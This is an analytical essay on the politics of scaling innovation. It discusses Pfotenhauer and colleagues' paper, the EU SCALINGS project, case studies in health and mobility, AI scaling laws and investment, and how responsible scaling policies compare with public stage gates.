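Fast growth makes scaling harder to govern while it is under way. A company that doubles in size every six months will be four times as large by the end of a one-year study, and blitzscaling aims for this kind of lead. Continuous scrutiny therefore requires someone who can make a company wait.

The authors mention several existing methods, including stage-gating, in which a project must pass a review before it can continue. Stilgoe had helped develop this method. British research funders used it on a plan to test climate-engineering equipment with a balloon and a hose, and an independent panel asked for more work on the social questions before any launch. The researchers cancelled the test in 2012, partly over a patent application. The review was enforceable because public funders controlled the money. Successive funding rounds act as stage gates in venture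 capital, but the investors who control them mostly want growth.

Pfotenhauer and colleagues mostly end with questions here, such as how public engagement could have grown along with Facebook from a Harvard dormitory to 2.5 billion users. They don't name any body with the power to slow a firm down, although they mention a lost licence when discussing Uber.

### Should easy scaling arouse suspicion?

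The authors don't treat nonscalability as a virtue, and they say their paper is "not necessarily an argument against scale or against scaling". They worry that the race to scale lets a few private actors close off many possible directions. They ask why the value of a ride-hailing company depends on its total number of rides and not on the health of the places where it operates.

But they finish with a stricter rule: wherever someone makes scaling look easy, people should suspect that the promoters have misunderstood something or left somebody out. They draw the rule from climate change, where a collective response has been hard to scale because people disagree about the problem, the solution and what matters, and because the effects differ from place to place.

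Mass vaccination is a hard case for this rule. Smallpox vaccine worked in both Brazil and Bangladesh, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Vaccination was easy to extend partly because people had developed a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a forked needle that took little training to use. Delaying the campaign in 1967 because it looked too simple would have led to more deaths, since smallpox was still killing perhaps two million people a year.

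The rule would still have prompted some useful questions. Late in the smallpox campaign, some vaccinators in South Asia used force on people who refused. In 2003 leaders in parts of northern Nigeria halted polio vaccination amid rumours that the vaccine caused infertility, and the virus spread to countries that had been free of it. A vaccine could be used almost unchanged in a new place, but planners could not assume that people there would trust those giving it. Planners who asked early who might refuse, and why, would have had a better chance of avoiding both problems.

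So the rule works as a reason to look for hidden work and missing objections, but vaccination doesn't support the claim that ease makes exclusion *likely*. The rule also has a logical problem. Pfotenhauer and colleagues already read public controversy as a sign of trouble, so if smooth expansion is a bad sign too, no result could count in a project's favour. The best solution is to apply the rule only to how promoters present a project. *A Cross-Disciplinary Analysis of the Complexities of Scaling Up eHealth Innovation* uses it this way, as grounds for suspecting narratives in which scaling up is smooth.

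### From questions to a checklist

SCALINGS, an EU-funded project that ran from September 2018 to September 2021, turned similar ideas into practical advice. It studied co-creation, in which companies, universities, officials and members of the public develop an innovation together. The Technical University of Munich lists Pfotenhauer as its project team, and the project's partners included the institutions of all four authors. This overlap in people and subject doesn't establish that SCALINGS paid for the article or that the project's other members agree with it.

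The project covered 10 countries, and its researchers completed over 40 case studies and 231 interviews, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 3* from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. They wanted to know whether something that worked at one site would work at another, for example whether a healthcare robot used in a Spanish hospital would work in a German one. CORDIS lists "socially robust scaling" as one of their planned frameworks but doesn't define it. Judging by the project's advice, it means expansion that adapts to each place and includes the people it affects.

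That advice appears in SCALINGS's 2021 policy roadmap, *Co-Creating European Futures*. The roadmap warns against treating knowledge transfer as "copy-paste" and offers a social impact assessment, a list of questions on topics such as recruitment, power, benefits and risks. On scaling up, it asks whether a project borrows an approach from elsewhere, how the new setting differs, and how the team will adjust.

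The roadmap includes short composite stories built from the fieldwork. In one, a town invites residents to discuss everyday problems, and they complain about overflowing bins. Officials propose sensors that would alert the waste company. The residents would rather report full bins by phone or through an existing online form. The town chooses the sensors anyway, because its money comes from a digitalisation programme and a local sensor company supports the project. A composite story can't show how often this happens, but this one shows how a funding condition can determine a town's choice before it consults residents.

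Pfotenhauer describes the roadmap as "a set of prompts" in CORDIS's *Think local, act global*, and expects it to become a "go-to resource" for policymaking and research funding. This ambition is somewhat at odds with the roadmap's warning against copy and paste. The defence is that people can use the same questions everywhere and still reach local answers. But they can also answer standard questions without much thought. In another of the roadmap's stories, a team testing autonomous vehicles in a shopping-centre car park sets up an information desk and reports whoever happens to be there as the engaged public.

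Pfotenhauer (2023), in *From “More Innovation” to “Better Innovation”?*, also worries about such box-ticking but is cautiously optimistic. He points to a 2019 recommendation on responsible neurotechnology by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that usually promotes innovation with few reservations. He also says that engineers at his university now ask his department for more help than it can give. Both examples are evidence of influence, though the OECD recommendation isn't binding.

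SCALINGS suggests that funders could "possibly" make its assessment mandatory for applicants. That could influence publicly funded projects, but a start-up with private investors could ignore it. The project's legal advice may be more useful. It describes experimental statutes, laws that a parliament passes for a limited period and evaluates before deciding whether to extend them. If a parliament permitted self-driving taxis this way, the permission would lapse unless lawmakers renewed it, and the company would have to make its case again after people had seen the cars on their streets.

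## How other researchers have used the paper, and what it explains about AI

One work from 2024 compares the ideas in "The Politics of Scaling" with rival explanations of why a Dutch hospital struggled to extend a new technology. Another from that year cites the paper in a single sentence, but its findings complicate the paper's account of experimentalism.

### A hospital and three street experiments

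A hospital's cardiology department gave patients devices to measure their weight, blood pressure and heart rate at home and send the readings to staff. *A Cross-Disciplinary Analysis of the Complexities of Scaling Up eHealth Innovation* draws on 14 interviews with people who built, used or managed this system, and compares three explanations of why health technology so rarely spreads. Management researchers want to find and remove barriers, such as missing insurance payments. Organisation researchers want to prepare local staff and routines for the technology. The "critical" explanation, which the study takes largely from science and technology studies (STS) and from Pfotenhauer and colleagues, is that the technology itself has to change in each new place.

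The interviews gave some support to all three. Inside the hospital, expansion depended on constant change. Up to 400 patients a day sent in data, which overwhelmed the nurses, so they began asking patients to watch their own readings. The department hired "eHealth consultants" to help patients, IT staff built a dashboard, and doctors kept adding devices. But an insurer can't easily agree to pay for something that is still changing, and a regulator can't easily certify it. The study concludes that the critical explanation leaves out the stability that expansion beyond one hospital seems to require.

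This is a fair criticism. Pfotenhauer and colleagues do ask where stability comes from and for whom it matters, but they leave those questions open and mostly warn about too much sameness. A patient at a second hospital has good reason to want the same device that passed the safety tests at the first. The study recommends payment and certification rules that leave room for local adaptation, but it doesn't specify how much a device can change before it needs retesting. It also included no interviews with patients, so it can't show whether they wanted the extra responsibility.

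Jung and Wentland (2024), in *Beyond scalable impacts*, cite the paper to support the point that people design experiments to produce scalable solutions. Both are close colleagues of its lead author, Pfotenhauer, at TUM. The SCALINGS project funded them, and they thank him for his comments. They compared a shared-mobility station in Munich, a traffic-calmed "Superblock" in Barcelona and an automated shuttle in the Austrian village of Koppl, using 31 interviews, fieldwork and documents.

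None of these experiments produced clear evidence that it had reduced traffic or car use. Evaluators in Munich could not separate the station's effect from that of a reopened side street, and the Koppl shuttle joined the public transport service for only two three-week periods. Governments continued or extended all three anyway. Organisers pointed to new citizens' initiatives, guidelines for other cities and requests from other mayors.

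In Pfotenhauer and colleagues' account of experimentalism, local success serves as proof. Jung and Wentland studied governments that went ahead without much proof, and they think this can be reasonable because an experiment also helps residents and officials work out what they want. They say that the re-election of Barcelona's mayor, Ada Colau, in 2019 democratically validated the Superblocks. That is generous, since her party came a close second with about a fifth of the vote and needed other parties' support to keep her in office. They also acknowledge that protesters are underrepresented among their interviewees.

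### Scaling "out", "up" and "deep"

Many researchers agree that copying a project is not enough, but still want to scale. Moore, Riddell and Vocisano (2015), in *Scaling out, scaling up, scaling deep*, offer popular terms for three ways to scale. A charity with a successful community kitchen could scale out by opening kitchens in other towns, scale up by getting a food waste law changed, or scale deep by changing how people think about hunger. These terms improve on counting the people reached, because a small project can have a large effect through a law. But all three describe ways to scale, so none fits a kitchen that should stay as it is.

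Agricultural research has a similar tendency. *Overcoming constraints of scaling* (May 2021) treats scaling in the African farming project Africa RISING as a social construct and examines who takes part and how innovations are judged ready, but it aims to help such projects scale better. In *Responsible scaling for transformative impact*, Kihoro, Schut and colleagues (2025) list mission-oriented innovation policy among the approaches that promote more inclusive innovation, whereas Pfotenhauer and colleagues had presented such policy as a symptom of the preoccupation with scale. Both could be right if a mission lets more people choose the projects but still favours projects that expand.

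Bögel, Augenstein and colleagues (2022), in *An interdisciplinary perspective on scaling in transitions*, observe that researchers who study sustainability transitions mostly understand scaling as growth, diffusion and expansion. In computing research, Lampinen, Rossitto and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial tensions in CSCW*, offer "proliferation" as one alternative metaphor, covering ways of spreading that vary by place.

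One of their examples is federated social media, in which separately run servers exchange posts while each community moderates its own server. This is a more concrete answer than any in "The Politics of Scaling" to how public involvement could have kept pace with Facebook. A drawback is that a harasser banned from one server can move to another.

### Hanna and Park's case against scale

*Against Scale* (Hanna and Park, 2020) reached similar conclusions about technology firms a year before "The Politics of Scaling", which doesn't cite it. Hanna worked at Google Research at the time. In what Hanna and Park call "scale thinking", people treat scalability as a moral good, so a system that doesn't scale seems wasteful. Scale thinking also requires people to measure growth and to reduce a system to a few core elements that can stay the same as it expands. Hanna and Park argue that this makes workers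 interchangeable and favours users who fit a standard pattern.

Both papers build on Tsing's account of scalability, but Hanna and Park go further in rejecting scale. They think its logic is incompatible with deep, equitable social change, and recommend mutual aid, in which people meet one another's needs while organising politically. Their main example is Bed-Stuy Strong, a network in Brooklyn that distributed food and money during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its lead automation engineer told a journalist that they were not looking for a system that scales. The developers built software to strengthen ties between neighbours, knowing that someone who donated one week might need help the next.

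Another of Hanna and Park's examples weakens their case against scale. The Black Panther Party's free breakfasts for children were mutual aid, but Hanna and Park also credit them with giving the federal government a model for a national school breakfast programme. If so, a good part of the benefit came from a government doing the same thing at scale. The federal programme presumably lost the Panthers' politics, a loss to anyone who shared them, but it fed far more children. Pfotenhauer and colleagues' more cautious position fits this example better, because they don't oppose scale as such.

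### Bigger models and more users

For an AI company, scaling can mean winning more users or training a model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), data and computation. Pfotenhauer and colleagues discuss scaling in the first sense.

Researchers at OpenAI measured the effect of model scaling in 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. When neither model size nor data held training back, the loss *L* fell with the computation *C* roughly as

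*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computation. In *AI's Scale* (2026), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. At fourfold growth a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years.

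The belief in scale is older than the supporting measurements in the 2020 paper. MacKenzie traces it to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate 40% lower than that of its best conventional rival. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom. Sam Altman later said OpenAI's founders had a "religious" level of belief that networks would keep improving as they got bigger.

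How developers scale models has changed since then. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used, and that a smaller model trained on more text could do better with the same amount of computation. From 2024, companies also improved their models a great deal by letting them work longer on each problem and by training them through trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. In February 2025 Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used "to train and run it". The exponent of 0.05 therefore describes an early stage of scaling and is not a sound basis for predicting what a model in 2026 can do.

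MacKenzie points out that a logarithm means diminishing returns. Each extra dollar does buy less improvement, but new models can still improve steadily if computation grows fast enough. If it grows fourfold every year, the 2020 formula gives a fall in loss of about 7% every year. This depends on someone paying a bill that keeps multiplying, which is why the financing matters so much.

### What AI weather forecasting adds

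The two kinds of scaling can reinforce each other. A platform with more users collects more data, trains a better model on it and attracts more users. Martin and Lin (2026), in *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology*, call this "entrepreneurial scale" and contrast it with the "state scale" of weather forecasting, in which national agencies combine observations from many countries into models of the whole atmosphere. Gaining users doesn't usually improve a weather app's forecasts, because someone still has to collect the observations. That can mean launching balloons or, as one meteorologist described it, asking to put "a 60 foot concrete pole in your front yard".

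Their 18 interviewees, meteorologists and others working in the American weather sector, described how AI could change this. Private firms own many sensors near the ground, but conventional global models can make little use of the data because hills and friction dominate how air moves there. An AI model does not have to use the same physical equations, so it might be able to use data from wind turbines or roadside sensors. A company could then make forecasts from its own data instead of selling the data to the national agency, a market one interviewee described as having "one customer per country".

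Insurers, water managers and the public rely on forecasts that national agencies give away or sell cheaply. If companies keep more observations to themselves, these shared forecasts could get worse even as private ones improve. This is a clear example of what Pfotenhauer and colleagues mean by the politics of scaling, since the harm would come from how the technology expands and could occur even with an excellent model. The harm is only a possibility, though. Martin and Lin mostly report expectations, from people chosen largely for their exposure to AI, and public agencies can adopt the same methods. The European forecasting centre already has meteorologists and AI researchers working together.

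Weather forecasting is another test of whether solutionism fits AI, and "technological fix" seems the better description. When technology companies produced a wave of AI weather models from 2022, many of the teams had no meteorologist and treated the weather as one more series of data to predict. They had a method and looked for a use for it, as solutionism would suggest. But they did not redefine the problem to suit the method, because people already wanted forecasts, and the new models produced them faster.

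Experimentalism only partly fits model scaling. Developers extrapolate from a local trial when they train small models, fit a curve and predict the loss of a much larger one. Unlike the demonstrations on the Berlin energy campus, this gives a numerical prediction that can turn out to be wrong when they train the larger model. Problems arise when people treat a lower loss or a higher test score as proof that a product will work in a clinic. At the Dutch hospital, many interviewees thought the monitoring system needed AI to pick out the patients who required attention, especially if it was to expand, but the hospital had not yet put that AI into use.

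Of the ideas in "The Politics of Scaling", future-oriented value fits AI best. MacKenzie cites estimates of $2.9 trillion in spending on data centres from 2025 to 2028, and $7.8 trillion in total AI investment from 2025 to 2030. He suggests two motives for spending this much despite diminishing returns: the hope of winning a market that rewards only the leader, and the hope that small gains will suddenly add up to general intelligence. Both justify spending now by what a much larger system might do later.

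### Is bigger better?

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) dispute the claims that improvement comes from size and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They argue that the demand for computation grows faster than performance, and that the race to build larger models draws attention away from uses in health, education and climate and leaves decisions to a few companies.

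The example of Maltese supports part of their case. Maltese has only about half a million native speakers, and much of the Maltese text online is bad machine translation. Lonneke van der Plas, a language researcher whom MacKenzie interviewed, says that training on all of this text gives a much worse system than training on a careful selection.

But the history of neural networks suggests the opposite. For years, these networks did worse than rival methods, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of their leading proponents, thought the algorithms were at fault. MacKenzie reports that he later concluded "it was mainly a question of scale". Large language models have also kept improving. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 usually failed to multiply two two-digit numbers. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

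It isn't clear how much of this progress came from size, since training methods and the time models spend on each problem changed too. A clinic also can't tell from a medal whether it needs a large model. The argument about concentrated power gets stronger if scaling works, because the few companies that can afford it then control something more valuable.

### Who decides, even if scaling works?

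Even if larger models deliver everything their developers hope for, somebody still has to decide where the power stations go, which problems get the computation and how fast the products spread. A gas-fired plant under construction in Pennsylvania, on a site meant to serve data centres, will generate 4.4 gigawatts. MacKenzie notes that all of Scotland needs only a little over 4 gigawatts at its winter peak. People who pay for a chatbot have chosen to use it, but neither they nor the people who live near the plant chose to have it built.

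A supporter of fast scaling could reply that delay also harms people. If AI speeds up the discovery of a medicine, a year of public consultation could lead to many deaths. This is a strong argument against slow procedures, but it doesn't establish that a company should choose the goals alone. Similarly, the low price of deworming pills didn't establish that school attendance was the right thing to buy.

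Stilgoe, one of the paper's four authors, has since written about AI in the journal *Science*. In *We need a Weizenbaum test for AI* (2023), named after the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, he proposed judging AI by its value to the public instead of by how intelligent it seems. His 2024 article, *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help*, recommends bringing ordinary people together to deliberate about AI. An assembly could go further than the paper's open questions and say which uses of AI people want. But assemblies usually only advise, so a company could ignore their recommendations.

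Some companies have written rules for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It required stronger safeguards as models gained dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. "Scaling" here means making models more powerful, but the policy resembles the stage gates that Pfotenhauer and colleagues mention.

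"The Politics of Scaling" calls for scrutiny before, during and after scaling. By that standard, an AI company's policy of testing its models against danger thresholds does well on timing. It applies while a model is still in development, when changing course is easier, and the people running the tests know the system better than any outside official could. It does less well on participation, because the company chooses which dangers count and where the thresholds lie, and it can rewrite the policy, as Anthropic has done more than once. A policy about catastrophic misuse also leaves out most of the paper's concerns, such as who loses work or who pays for the electricity.

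Anthropic would also decide how long any pause lasted and how much improvement was enough to end it. Under the kind of experimental statute SCALINGS describes, a parliament would make those decisions, though it would need its own experts to check the company's tests.
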